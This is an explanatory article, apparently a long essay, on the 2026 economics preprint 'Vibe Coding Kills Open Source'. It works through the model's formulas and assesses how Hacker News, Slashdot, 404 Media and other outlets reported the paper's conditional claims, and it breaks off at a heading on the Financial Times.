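# How the tech press received and criticised the preprint "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source"

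## The preprint and the open-source economy it describes

Open-source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may use, change and share under the terms of its licence. Most commercial programs contain some of it. In January 2026 four economists posted "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source", a preprint on what happens to the supply of open-source software when AI systems start doing the programming. A preprint, which economists usually call a working paper, is a paper made public before other specialists have reviewed it for a journal. The paper reached the top of Hacker News, a forum that many programmers read, and spread from there and the trade press to the Financial Times.

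Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, argue that AI agents make software cheaper to produce but also reduce the contact with users through which many people who maintain open-source projects earn a return. If maintainers earn only through that contact, more use of AI agents leads to fewer and lower-quality open-source projects, and leaves people worse off even though programming is more productive.

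The "if" in that second sentence matters a good deal. Knowing what maintainers do each day and who pays for that work helps explain why.

### One app and the packages under it

Suppose a developer is building an ordering app for a bakery. Customers have to choose a day to collect their cakes, so the app needs a calendar. Instead of writing one, she uses a single command to install a package, a reusable piece of software that other programs build on. The calendar package depends on a second package that does arithmetic with dates, which depends on a third that holds the world's time-zone rules. The command installs all three. She has probably never heard of the other two, but a mistake in the time-zone rules could still put an order on the wrong day.

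Each of these packages has one or more maintainers, who keep it working, review changes that strangers propose and answer questions. A maintainer may be an engineer at a large company or a student working in their spare time. The licence lets anybody copy the code without paying, so any income a maintainer earns from the package has to come from something other than selling copies. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, illustrates this with Next.js, a popular package for building websites. Its licence is so permissive that Cloudflare, a large internet company, could have developed its own version from the code at any time. In his view, the value lay in being able to read and repair the code, in the community around it, in a hosted version that spares users the trouble of running it, and in the people who had spent years on the problem.

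Real applications depend on much more open-source software than the bakery's. According to a trade article reposted by the technology firm Kapernikov, the average application contains more than 1,100 open-source components. The article also cites a 2024 estimate by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. A cartoon from the web comic xkcd, a standing joke among programmers, shows all modern digital infrastructure resting on one small block that a random person in Nebraska maintains without thanks. Koren linked to the cartoon when he defended the paper on the social network Bluesky, and asked people not to take that person for granted.

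A developer working by hand compares a few candidates for the calendar, chooses one and reads its documentation on the project's website, where she may notice that the maintainer also sells a more advanced version with online booking. A week later she finds that the calendar skips 29 February. She files a bug report and asks a question in public, and the answer helps the next person with the same problem. All of this is direct engagement, which means things users do that a maintainer can see or earn from.

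A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, chooses packages and runs tools on a user's instructions. With one, she types that customers need to pick a collection day. The agent selects the calendar package, installs it and the two packages it depends on, writes the code that connects them to the app and tests the result. If 29 February is missing, the agent may work around the problem inside her app. The calendar's download counter goes up by one, as before, but its maintainer learns nothing else. This is mediated use, in which someone uses a package through an AI agent without engaging with it directly. The economists use "vibe coding" to mean building software this way, with an agent that selects and assembles the packages, though other writers define the term more narrowly or broadly.

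The maintainers of the date package and the time-zone package would not have heard from her in either case. Invisible dependence is much older than AI, and the example suggests that agents should hurt some packages more than others. Developers choose the calendar by name, so it has visitors to lose, while the time-zone package had few to begin with. The economists acknowledge as a limitation that their model treats packages as alike except in quality, although some are infrastructure that many programs depend on but few people see, and others are highly visible but have few dependents. They allow that there could be winners as well as losers.

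### How maintainers gain from a project

Bleasel sorts people who release code roughly into those who want to build a company or a product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who write code to make other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. Economists have long puzzled over the last group. In a 2002 article that the four economists cite, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explained much apparently unpaid work as an investment in reputation, since a programmer whose good code is public can expect better job offers later and enjoys the esteem of other programmers in the meantime.

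The table lists the main ways a maintainer can gain, with a rough judgement of whether each needs users to visit the project or write to its maintainer.

| Way of gaining | How it works | Does it need users to visit or write? |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other programmers come to know the maintainer's name and work | Yes, for the most part |
| Job offers | An employer comes across the project and likes what it finds | Yes, for the most part |
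| Consulting | A company that uses the package writes to ask for paid help | Yes |
| Paid add-ons or hosting | People reading the free documentation discover a product for sale | Yes |
| Sponsorship | Users or firms give money, for instance through GitHub Sponsors | Partly: donors have to know the project exists |
| Grants and public money | A foundation or a government pays for the upkeep | No |
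| Enterprise licences | A large company pays for special terms or guarantees | No, or only through its purchasing department |
| Salary | An employer that relies on the package pays staff to maintain it | No |
| Own use and enjoyment | The maintainer needs the tool, or likes making it | No |

The answers in the last column are less certain than they look in the table. An employer usually has to learn that a package matters before it pays anyone to maintain it. A firm's engineers can find a package worth sponsoring by checking their own software's dependencies, without visiting the project's site. Download figures can sustain a developer's reputation to some extent, but if only agents choose a package, fewer people can name its author.

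Koren and colleagues combine all these returns into one quantity, the reward a developer gets per user. They use "engagement" broadly to cover sales, discovery by other developers and offers of work. In their main case, the whole reward shrinks as direct use falls. Elsewhere, they let part of it come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as enterprise licences and foundation grants.

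"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" cites a 2024 survey which estimated that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, mainly through their employees' labour. That support doesn't depend on visits from users, which counts against reading the preprint's main case as a description of open source as a whole. However, the total doesn't show how the labour is spread across projects, and any particular maintainer may get none of it.

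The economists' story fits paid add-ons best, and they had a recent example in Tailwind CSS, a free package for styling web pages. A company, Tailwind Labs, funds work on it by selling products to its users. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Adam Wathan, blamed AI after laying off three workers. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that the case supports the economists' worry, because "you can't upsell agents in the docs". But he disagrees with the conclusion they draw. In his view, the company is separate from the project it subsidises, and a business built alongside an open-source project can fail without the project dying. He sees open source as a way for a community to develop software, and says it was never a business model.

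Whitacre divides open-source funding into commercial activity like Tailwind's, voluntary payments that bring social approval, and taxation. His best example of tax funding is the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public fund. He discloses that he is directly involved in two of the voluntary schemes he recommends, the Open Source Pledge and the Open Source Endowment. His distinction between a project and the company beside it is still useful. The table's rows describe what people receive, and a fall in any of them affects the supply of packages only to the extent that it leads those people to stop maintaining old projects or decide against starting new ones.

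### Four economists and a model from international trade

Miklós Koren, who led the work, is professor of economics at Central European University (CEU) in Vienna. According to his CEU profile, he received his doctorate from Harvard in 2005, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and at Princeton, and researches international trade and economic development. Gábor Békés has taught at the same university, and an older Bruegel biography lists his subjects as trade, regional development and firm performance. Julian Hinz is professor of international economics at Bielefeld University and heads the trade policy group at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, according to his Bocconi profile. The fourth author is Aaron Lohmann. The post that announced the paper tagged CEU's economics department and the Kiel Institute, and described the work as a "theory paper with numbers and policy recs".

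The trade economists who wrote the preprint took up programming partly because an app uses packages much as a machine uses imported parts. According to the citation counts in EconPapers' *Details about Miklós Koren*, the most cited journal article by Koren, one of the economists, is about how manufacturers become more productive by buying parts and materials from abroad. The preprint's formula for how much users gain from having an AI agent as an extra option closely resembles one that trade economists use for the gains from imported goods.

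The model's design also comes from trade economics. Koren and colleagues started from Marc Melitz's 2003 model of why some firms export and others do not. In Melitz's model, firms pay to enter a market before they know how productive they will be. Exporting has its own fixed cost, so only the more productive firms do it, and competition drives the least productive out of business. In outline, the paper's model replaces firms with developers, productivity with package quality, and exporting with release as open source.

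On Bluesky, Koren said the team chose this framework because it best captured the relevant mechanisms, and he pointed to how well it predicts which firms export and how competition forces others out. Those predictions concern trade, and developers may not decide to publish code for reasons that resemble a firm's reasons for exporting. The comparison is a poor fit for Bleasel's third kind of programmer, who expects nothing back. Koren also wrote that the model needed more work on its empirical calibration, the step in which economists choose its numbers to match data.

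He also has a 2026 working paper, *The Directions of Technical Change*, on when knowledge workers adopt generative AI. Koren and colleagues filed the open-source paper under subject codes for technological change, software and network formation, but not trade.

The economists acknowledge two public grants, and neither project's description mentions AI or open source. The first, from the European Research Council, funds a project called MACROMGR on the macroeconomics of managers. CORDIS's *How management practices shape productivity*, an entry in the European Union's database of research projects, describes a study of how managers' skills affect productivity, using decades of data on firms and top managers in Germany and Hungary. CEU gives the amount as €1,445,309 and the dates as October 2023 to October 2028. The second grant is Hungarian and is apparently the one described in HUN-REN's *Recently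 supported project of KRTK studies the role of managers*. That grant, from the National Research, Development and Innovation Office, supports a five-year project under Koren on the same theme, with data from the same two countries.

### Dates and versions

The preprint's title page is dated 23 January 2026, and the article that Kapernikov reposted gives that as the day of posting. The listing on arXiv, the public repository where the economists put the paper, appears to be two days older. Small gaps of this kind are common, and coverage may give either date.

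In February the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, issued the paper as discussion paper 21145. This gave it a wider audience among economists, but a discussion paper is still a working paper. In late November 2026 EconPapers listed it among Koren's working papers, not his journal articles.

*Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, an article discussed on the forum Tildes, credits Koren's team with experiments on six coding models. In these experiments, packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads without a matching rise in the engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The January text of the preprint contains no such experiments, so they come from either a later revision or other work. Until that is settled, the finding cannot count as evidence for the paper as it first appeared.

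## What the paper predicts, and under which conditions

The experiments on coding models came after the January preprint. On the podcast Practical AI in April 2026, Koren described them as a new part of the paper, with preliminary results. The four economists' preprint is mainly a theoretical model, a set of equations for how developers and users respond to incentives. Koren told the host that the idea came to him in late 2025, when his social media feeds filled up with apps people had made with AI. He wondered why he would download one when an agent could make him the same thing to his own specification.

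### What developers and users do in the model

Developers move first, each putting effort into building a package before knowing how good it will be. Quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which most packages are ordinary and a few are far better than the rest. After learning the quality of her package, each developer decides whether to release it as open source. Releasing it takes further work, such as choosing a licence, writing documentation and answering strangers' questions. She releases it only if she expects the reward from users to justify that work, so packages below a certain quality stay unreleased.

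Developers keep starting projects as long as the expected reward exceeds the cost of building one. Entry is the number of developers who start projects, and variety is the number of packages they release.

The developer of the bakery app then chooses from several calendar packages. Developers' tastes differ, so the best package gets the most users but not all of them. She either works with her chosen package directly or leaves it to an agent. Like her, the typical user the economists have in mind is a programmer, one who combines existing packages into a script, a data pipeline or an internal tool. They assume that the total number of users is fixed, so in their model AI brings in nobody who couldn't program before.

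Developers also use packages to build other packages. When more and better ones are available, the next project costs less to build, which draws in more developers, who add more packages. The economists call this the "software-begets-software" effect, and it also works in reverse when packages disappear.

Most of the argument depends on seven symbols. The economists drew their preferred values largely from studies of other markets and of coding assistants, except for v = 0.7, which is illustrative rather than measured.

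| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Share of use that is mediated | 0.7 |
| u | Productivity gain: how much more a package of given quality is worth once the AI option exists | 1.49 |
| π | Reward a developer gets per user | 1 before AI |
| β | Weight of existing software, as opposed to labour, in building new software | 1/3 |
| γ | How similar packages are in quality (a lower γ means more outstanding ones) | 3 |
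| σ | How readily users switch from one package to another | 1.5 |
| θ | How readily users switch between direct use and an agent | 3 |

The productivity gain follows from v and θ:

$$u = (1-v)^{-1/\theta}$$

With 70% of use going through agents, u is 0.3 to the power of −1/3, or about 1.49, so users get 49% more out of each package than they did before agents existed. The gain would be smaller if θ were higher, because users would find the two options more interchangeable and benefit less from having both. The economists point out that this makes rapid adoption hard to interpret. People may be switching to agents because agents are much better, or because they are slightly better and switching is easy. Open source does worse in the second case, since it loses the same amount of engagement but gains less productivity.

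Even without AI, the model has fewer open-source projects than would be best for society, because developers collect only part of what users gain. The economists estimate that users receive roughly a thousand times what developers spend. In the podcast, Koren used a similar figure to explain why open-source projects need so many users. They earn almost nothing per user, whereas a company that sells software can survive on a few rich clients.

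### When only developers use AI

In the paper's model, AI makes software easier to develop but reduces users' engagement with projects. The short-run theorem isolates the first effect by assuming that developers build with AI while users still read documentation and visit project websites, so π does not change.

At the values in the table, entry then rises by about 16%, and average quality and user welfare each rise by about 5%. ("Welfare" in this model means the benefit users get from software, because developers as a group break even and have no surplus to count.) Variety doesn't change, which seems odd at first, since more people are building software and doing it more cheaply.

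An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose users generate a total reward of 100 and releasing a package costs 1. With γ = 3 and σ = 1.5, the paper's formulas imply that the average released package earns twice its release cost, so the total reward supports 50 packages. If building a package costs 0.5, 100 developers start one and half of them release it. When AI lowers the building cost to 0.43, 116 developers start one, but the total reward is still 100 and still supports only 50 packages. The extra competition raises the quality a package needs to be worth releasing, and the additional projects stay private.

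The economists note that the exact cancellation depends on the Pareto distribution. If quality followed a different distribution, variety could rise or fall a little.

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" connects the unreleased projects with "AI slop", code that people generate and upload without anyone else ever using it. The evidence for this is thin. The paper cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who said that AI-generated slop made up 20% of the security reports he received in 2025, and it also cites rising uploads to public repositories. False security reports waste a maintainer's time, but they aren't new projects, and code in a public repository is arguably released already.

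Better evidence comes from a study by Demirer and colleagues, summarised in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). It found that AI coding tools increased projects and releases less than commits, the individual changes that programmers save. This roughly matches the theorem's prediction that more work is started than released. The study also found more new applications in software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use. This fits less well, because those applications were released, whereas the theorem predicts no change in the number of released packages. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes the economists' result as a theoretical prediction and concludes that researchers should measure continued use and maintenance instead of just counting new projects.

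### When users switch to agents as well

The long-run theorem adds the second effect. It also assumes that maintainers earn only from direct engagement, so that π falls in proportion to 1 − v, and the paper's title depends on this condition. Koren and colleagues state the condition in their abstract and call it the "traditional business model" in the body of the paper.

When 70% of use goes through agents, π, the reward per user, drops to 30% of its old level. In the invented example, the total reward falls from 100 to 30, which is enough to support 15 packages instead of 50. The 70% fall in variety is close to being an assumption, because variety is proportional to the reward per user, and the economists assume that this reward falls by exactly the share of use that moves to agents.

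The fall in entry takes more working out:

$$\frac{\text{entry after}}{\text{entry before}} = (1-v)^{\,1+\beta(1/\sigma-1/\theta)/\eta}, \qquad \eta = 1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

Here η is 8/9 and the exponent is 1.125. Since 0.3 to the power of 1.125 is 0.258, entry falls by about 74%. In the invented example, 26 developers start a project, down from 100.

Entry falls by more than the reward because the software-begets-software effect now works in reverse. In this scenario, AI on its own would cut the cost of building a new open-source project by about an eighth. But developers eventually have far fewer packages to build on, which leaves the cost about 16% higher than before AI, even though every remaining package is easier to use.

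Average quality falls by only about 5%. Welfare combines average quality, the productivity gain and variety, with variety raised to the power of 1/σ:

$$\frac{\text{welfare after}}{\text{welfare before}} = 0.951 \times 1.494 \times 0.3^{2/3} \approx 0.64$$

Users are about 36% worse off. Having agents raises their welfare by 49%, but losing 70% of the packages outweighs that gain because it multiplies their welfare by only 0.45.

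The result also depends on θ being larger than σ. The economists assume this, reasoning that two ways of using the same calendar are closer substitutes than two different calendars. That seems reasonable, and how quickly programmers took up agents supports it to some extent. If the assumption were false, average quality and user welfare would rise even if maintainers earned only from direct engagement, but variety would still fall by 70%.

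### How far the reward can fall

The economists then drop the traditional business model and ask how much of the reward must remain for entry to stay at its old level. The answer depends on how strongly entry responds to each effect. At the paper's values, a 1% rise in the reward increases entry by about 1.25%, while a 1% rise in u increases it by about 0.375%. The productivity effect is weaker because AI makes easier only the part of development that consists of using existing software, which β sets at a third.

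So a large productivity gain offsets only a small loss of reward. The bound is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ge (1-v)^{\omega}, \qquad \omega = \frac{1/\theta}{1/\beta+1/\sigma-1/\gamma}$$

where π₀ is the reward per user before AI. With the example's values, ω is (1/3) ÷ (10/3), or 0.1, and 0.3 to the power of 0.1 is 0.887. The reward can fall by about 11% before entry drops below its old level. Under the traditional business model it falls by 70%.

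The paper's two 84% figures come from comparing those numbers. Maintainers can afford to lose about 11 points out of the 70 that are at risk, or 16% of them, and have to keep the other 84%. They could do so in either of two ways:

- If all of a maintainer's reward depends on use, each person who uses the package through an agent has to contribute at least 84% as much as a direct user. This is what the economists' proposal for AI companies to share revenue with maintainers would try to bring about.
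- If people who use agents contribute nothing, at least 84% of the reward before AI has to have come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package.

The economists judge that enterprises and foundations provide substantial funding, but well short of that level in many parts of open source. They also write that under the traditional business model the ecosystem "cannot survive widespread AI adoption". That claim is about as bleak as the title, but it depends on the same condition, and they ask readers to take the paper "not as a doom prophecy but as a call to action". They want to change how maintainers get paid rather than slow the adoption of AI, because they think its benefits are too large.

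### When part of the revenue is protected

Both 84% figures describe what it would take to keep as many developers starting projects as before. Under the paper's formulas, it would take much less to keep users from ending up worse off. The calculation that follows isn't in the paper, but it uses only the paper's equations.

Let α be the share of the original reward that doesn't depend on direct use, and suppose that people who use agents contribute nothing to the rest. The reward per user becomes

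$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1-v)$$

If half of the reward is protected (α = 0.5), the reward falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of its original level. The variety of packages available to users also falls by 35%, but welfare rises by about 14% because the productivity gain more than makes up for the loss. The table compares this case with the two theorems. All the figures are calculations from the paper's formulas at the values given earlier.

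| Change from before AI | Only developers use AI | 70% mediated use, no revenue protected | 70% mediated use, half of revenue protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user | None | −70% | −35% |
| Cost of building a project | −14% | +16% | −4% |
| Entry | +16% | −74% | −32% |
| Variety | None | −70% | −35% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% | +1% |
| User welfare | +5% | −36% | +14% |

Users break even when the productivity gain cancels the loss of variety, which happens when π/π₀ = (1 − v)^(σ/θ). Here that is √0.3, or about 0.55, so the reward per user can fall by about 45% before users are worse off, whereas entry declines once the reward falls by more than 11%. Solving 0.3 + 0.7α = 0.55 gives α ≈ 0.35.

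When roughly 35% to 84% of revenue is protected, the model predicts that fewer people start open-source projects but users are better off. Someone who cares about open source as a community might still see that as a serious loss. The paper's abstract describes a different outcome, in which there is less open source and people are also worse off.

Protecting 35% of the revenue may not be enough to break even. With θ = 4, which the economists consider as plausible as θ = 3, the break-even share rises to about 48%, and the gain from protecting half of the revenue shrinks from 14% to less than 2%. The break-even share also rises if users are less willing to switch between packages than σ = 1.5 implies, and the economists call 1.5 an upper bound.

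In the formula, "protected" revenue is the part that doesn't depend on direct engagement. It is paid per user, so every package receives it in proportion to how many people use it, directly or through an agent. Real grants and salaries reach only some projects, so half of the money in open source could be independent of direct engagement while most maintainers had no protection.

In their conclusion, the economists give another threshold, based on a "vibe discount", the share of the reward that a maintainer loses when a user switches to an agent. They write that quality declines with adoption if this discount is larger than σ/θ, which is one half at the values used here. This is correct when adoption is just beginning, but at v = 0.7 the discount can reach about 65% under the same formulas before average quality or welfare drops below its old level. A discount between the two figures produces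 an early decline followed by a recovery.

The formula is probably a poor guide at very high levels of adoption, where it predicts a recovery. Because u grows without limit as v approaches 1, any protected revenue at all eventually leaves users better off. With a fifth of revenue protected, they are about 15% worse off at v = 0.7 but about 5% better off at v = 0.95. It is hard to believe that open source would recover because the last few programmers gave up direct use.

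### The maintainers who stay

Even in the worst case in the table, a surviving package of a given quality earns about 8% more than it did before AI. The total number of users is fixed and most rival packages have gone, so their users have moved to the packages that remain, and each survivor has about 3.6 times as many users as before. Only 30% of them engage with it directly, but that is still about 1.08 times the number of users it had before AI.

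A collapse in visits to a maintainer's website is consistent with the model, which compares one settled state with another and leaves out the time in between. If mediated use rose to 70% tomorrow, before any project had closed, each maintainer's reward would fall by the full 70% and recover only as others gave up. If the model is right, Tailwind Labs' layoffs would belong to this period. The model doesn't show how long the period lasts, or whether the maintainers who give up during it are the ones with the weakest packages.

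A similar gap between immediate and eventual effects explains a contradiction in the paper. In the introduction, the economists state that the quality a project needs to be worth releasing goes up, but in the long-run theorem it goes down slightly. The introduction describes the effect before the number of developers adjusts, and the theorem describes it afterwards. The quality threshold depends on both the number of developers and the reward per user. If the reward falls by 70% and the number of developers stays the same, the threshold rises by about 49%, because a package has to attract many more users to cover its release cost. But the number of developers then falls by 74%. With fewer competitors, weaker packages become worth releasing again, and the threshold ends up about 5% below where it started. In the invented example, for every 100 projects developers used to start, they released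 50. They now start 26 and release 15, or 58%.

The economists also write, mistakenly, that entry rises when releasing a package becomes more expensive. Under their assumption that γ is larger than σ, their formula gives the opposite result. The direction matters because AI may well make releasing cheaper. Koren said so on Practical AI, listing licences, documentation and uploading among the chores that AI reduces, but the January model holds the cost of releasing fixed.

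"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" also holds the labour cost of a new project fixed. In its model, AI helps developers only by making existing packages easier to use, although coding agents also write new code.

In the formulas, if AI halved the cost of releasing a package and nothing else changed, variety in the worst case would fall by 40% instead of 70%, and welfare by about 17% instead of 36%. Average quality would be 22% lower, since cheaper releases let in weaker packages. Halving only the cost of labour would reduce the welfare loss to about 24%. If both costs were halved, users would be only about 2% worse off than before AI, though they would still have 40% fewer packages to choose from.

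## How news outlets reported the paper

News reports left out nearly all of this arithmetic. Readers of a technology site can do without it, but the condition behind it matters more to them. The economists predict that open source will shrink and users will end up worse off if maintainers earn money only through direct engagement. Without the word "only", this becomes a different and much bolder claim. Some journalists kept the condition, some dropped it, and a few stated as fact that maintainers earn their money through direct engagement.

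Most of the reports drew on the same material: the abstract, some figures about Tailwind CSS and whatever Koren had said to a journalist.

### Hacker News and The Register

In late January, the paper first reached a large audience on Hacker News, where readers left about 150 comments in roughly two hours. The thread had 285 comments by 3 February, according to a moderator who linked to it from a second Hacker News discussion, msolujic's *How vibe coding is killing open source* (2026).

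Koren also spoke to The Register, a British technology news site. PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper*, published in late January, brought his main remarks to a wider audience. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that its AI model Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the company's code. Koren took this rapid adoption as a sign that programmers find it easy to switch to vibe coding, and concluded that "human attention towards producers of OSS [open-source software] is shrinking".

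Amodei's figure isn't enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic sells the tool in question, so its engineers are hardly typical. An engineer can also have an agent write most of her code and still read a package's documentation herself, in which case the maintainer loses nothing. In the paper, Koren and colleagues cite a better number for general adoption, an estimate that by the end of 2024 AI wrote 29–30% of the Python functions that American contributors put on GitHub, the main site for hosting code. That estimate also doesn't measure how much attention maintainers lost.

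Koren was otherwise much milder than the paper's title. "High-quality projects can still thrive," he said, and he didn't expect large projects to disappear overnight. He expected new projects to struggle more with the "cold start problem", the difficulty of attracting users before a project has any. He also thought that people who maintain "marginally successful" projects might become discouraged and stop, including the proverbial person in Nebraska who maintains software that many others depend on.

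The paper's formulas support part of this. Even with no protected revenue, a surviving package of a given quality earns slightly more than before AI, so a good project can thrive. But there would be far fewer good projects, because the 74% fall in entry cuts the number of excellent packages by the same proportion.

"Marginally successful" also covers more projects than it seems to. If mediated use jumped to 70% before any developer had left, seven in ten released packages would no longer earn enough to justify their upkeep. In the January model, a new package gets as many users as an old one of the same quality, so the model has no cold start problem. Koren's worry about that problem is reasonable, but he was adding to the paper when he raised it.

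PC Gamer quoted the sentence of the abstract that contains the condition, but its own opening said the paper claims that vibe coding "is actively damaging" open-source developers, as if the economists had observed the damage. As a real case, the magazine cited the layoffs at Tailwind Labs and quoted the chief executive at some length. Visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 although Tailwind was more popular than ever, and the documentation was the only way people found out about the company's paid products. Tailwind closely fits the economists' condition, but most packages have no paid products for visitors to find.

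### Hackaday and its readers

Hackaday, a site for people who build their own electronics, covered the paper on 2 February. Its writer called the paper a "pre-print" and sensibly wrote that vibe coding "might" endanger open source and that the size of the effect was unclear. However, the article left out the condition and described the paper's conclusion as resting on "observed patterns and some modelling". This description gives the observations too much weight and the model too little. The prediction comes from the model, and the patterns the economists observed, such as the fall in public questions about Tailwind, are their reasons for building it.

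Hackaday's most interesting point, also missing from the model, was that vibe coding replaces the "organic" choice of libraries (another word for packages) with whatever was most common in the AI model's training data. The economists describe agents as selecting packages, but in their equations users pick the package themselves, so an agent never steers anyone towards a famous one. If real agents do, unknown projects would fare worse than the January model implies, and famous ones better. That would also provide a mechanism for Koren's remark about cold starts, which the paper does not.

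Readers disputed whether agents behave this way. On Hacker News, the commenter charcircuit wrote that Claude searches the web for current libraries, much as a person would. A Hackaday reader accepted that AI might steer him towards prominent libraries, but said he would otherwise use whatever Google ranked highest. Neither remark resolves the concern, because an agent that searches still has to choose among the results, and it may choose in much the same way for millions of users.

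The rest of the article was mostly the writer's own case against AI coding. The writer expected JavaScript, Python and web technologies to suffer first, and doubted that the tools make programmers more productive or that a revenue-sharing scheme would reach small projects. The writer also claimed that an AI model won't submit usable bug reports. The reader who had mentioned Google replied that he still runs into library bugs when he works with an AI, and can still report them. Under the paper's assumptions, he would count as a direct user while doing so, even if an AI had written his code.

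The Hacker News thread about the article was smaller and less patient than the January one. One commenter dismissed the piece as a set of links to its writer's earlier articles against AI. Others had more to say about the subject:

- A user called arjie no longer needed some packages at all. Instead of learning a tool that a friend had found on GitHub, arjie had an agent write a new one to order.
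- A maintainer of several projects, jph, had seen more forged contributions in the previous two months, complete with fake profile photos, but also more genuine ones from people with no track record.
- To ivan_gammel, the loss of small libraries would be a good thing, because each is a way for attackers to get into other people's software.
- Another commenter asked whether contact with users wasn't what burned maintainers out in the first place.

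These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and jph's experience in particular could be unusual. But arjie's habit shows a gap in the January model, which assumes that every user depends on some released package and chooses only which one and how to use it. The model leaves out users who ask an agent to write the calendar from scratch, a temptation Koren himself had described on Practical AI. A package that nobody uses gains nothing from any scheme that pays by use, so the omission probably makes the paper too optimistic about small packages.

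### Slashdot and Dataconomy

Slashdot, a long-running site where readers discuss short summaries of technology news, covered the paper on 3 February. Its summary made clear that four economists had built a model, but presented the model's main assumption as fact: "Open-source maintainers monetize through documentation visits, bug reports, and community interaction."

Slashdot's summary also gave both of the paper's 84% figures without explaining that they are based on 70% mediated use and the goal of keeping entry at its old level. It said the model showed variety and quality falling "even as total usage rises". The model can't produce that result because its number of users is fixed, though Tailwind's download count has risen.

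The missing condition shaped much of the argument in the 106 comments below the summary. A user called Luthair objected, in a comment that other readers rated highly, that the summary described a minority of open source, and that paid support contracts and corporate contributions were much more common. Another user, allo, who had hardly ever seen an advertisement in a project's documentation, asked, "Open source is monetized through documentation visits?" Others explained that Tailwind's pages promote its paid products and that a documentation site may have a donation button, which an agent will never press.

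A third reader listed the open-source programs he was using to write his comment, including Firefox and Linux, and said that almost none of them depended on this kind of income. Someone testing a new version of Debian, a Linux system, replied that Firefox wouldn't play video on most websites because it relied on separate libraries, and the new version didn't yet supply usable ones. Well-funded programs can depend on parts that get little of the money. The Firefox example shows this dependence, although packaging caused the fault, not a lack of funds.

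The economists would have agreed with much of Luthair's objection. They cite a market report that attributes more than 69% of 2022 spending on open-source services to large enterprises, and they write that income from engagement matters more for small teams and individuals. Several Slashdot readers were therefore disputing the summary rather than the paper's argument, though their objection is fair when applied to the title.

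The most careful of the early reports, *Research: Vibe coding AI threatens open source ecosystem* (Gülen, 2026), appeared the same day on the technology site Dataconomy. Gülen wrote that vibe coding "may erode" open source and attributed the forecast to a model. He also kept a version of the paper's condition that open source earns its money "primarily" through direct engagement. His one clear error was crediting the paper to researchers in Vienna and Kiel but not Bielefeld.

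Gülen's "primarily" faithfully paraphrases an overstatement in the paper's introduction. The economists use "only" in the abstract, as their theorem requires, but in the introduction they state the same result for maintainers who "primarily" earn through direct engagement. Under their own formulas, users can end up either better or worse off when most revenue comes from engagement. If 60% of maintainers' revenue comes from direct engagement, the other 40% is protected, and 70% of use goes through agents, then about 41% fewer developers start projects, but users end up about 4% better off. That calculation sets θ to 3. If θ is 4, users end up about 7% worse off.

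### From "may" to "is"

By 5 February the independent news site 404 Media had published the boldest report on the paper, *Vibe Coding Is Killing Open Source Software, Researchers Argue*. It begins by saying that, according to the study, vibe coding is killing open-source software and "it's happening faster than anyone predicted". The economists did not measure such a decline or its speed, and they did not compare anything with earlier predictions.

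"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" calls the arrival of AI in programming an "extremely fast" shock. It cites a test in which AI models try to fix real faults in software projects. The best score was 1.96% in 2024, and a later Claude model had reached 74.2% by early 2026. The paper also says the decline of open source "can be rapid", but this is a prediction from its equations. 404 Media appears to have combined the measured speed of AI's progress with the predicted decline of open source, and so reported that a collapse was already under way.

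404 Media had also interviewed Koren, and other outlets reused his remarks. SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* quotes his warnings that "you cannot just freeze the current state of OSS and live off of that", and that if open source collapses, "vibe coding will go down with it". The first remark is hard to dispute, since somebody has to repair faults and keep up with new devices. The second holds only loosely in the January model, where the share of use that goes through agents depends on how good the agents are and how readily users switch to them. That share would stay at 70% however many packages closed, though people would get less out of vibe coding.

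SlashGear, a consumer technology site, strayed furthest from the text. It reported that the economists "found" that AI is mining open-source repositories and "not contributing anything new". "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" is about maintainers' income, and doesn't examine what AI companies take for training or what AI systems contribute in return. SlashGear also attached to the paper a familiar argument that human-written training examples will run out.

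SlashGear's figures were closer to the source but no longer meant the same thing. It reported that AI cuts development costs by about 10–12%, while maintainers "could lose up to 70% of their revenue". The January text gives 12%, and its formula gives a little under 10% if θ is 4, so the range is defensible. The 70% comes from the economists' illustrative value for the share of mediated use and is not an estimate of anyone's losses. "Up to" makes it sound like the top of a measured range, but a higher assumed share would have given a bigger loss.

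The German technology publisher heise handled the model better. In *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, Masiero wrote that the researchers had built a model from economic principles, and he described its result as a race between cheaper development and weaker engagement. He quoted the economists' main finding with its condition, in the version that uses the word "primarily".

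Elsewhere in the article, Masiero presented the condition as fact, writing that many developers "are motivated solely by direct interaction with and feedback from the community". The economists' assumption is slightly different, since they count sales and job offers as rewards along with appreciation. He also called Tailwind one of many projects that the boom had affected, although the economists document falling traffic and revenue only for Tailwind. The least accurate line is directly under the headline, according to which the study recommends that open-source software be available only for a fee. The economists propose that AI companies pay maintainers, which would leave the software free to copy. The English text is a machine-assisted translation of a German article, which may explain some of its oddities, such as the use of "well-being" where the economists wrote that vibe coding lowers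 "welfare".

Tech Newsday published a shorter notice, *Study warns AI "vibe coding" could weaken open-source software* (2026), on 9 February. Like Dataconomy, it omitted Bielefeld and used cautious verbs.

### The Financial Times

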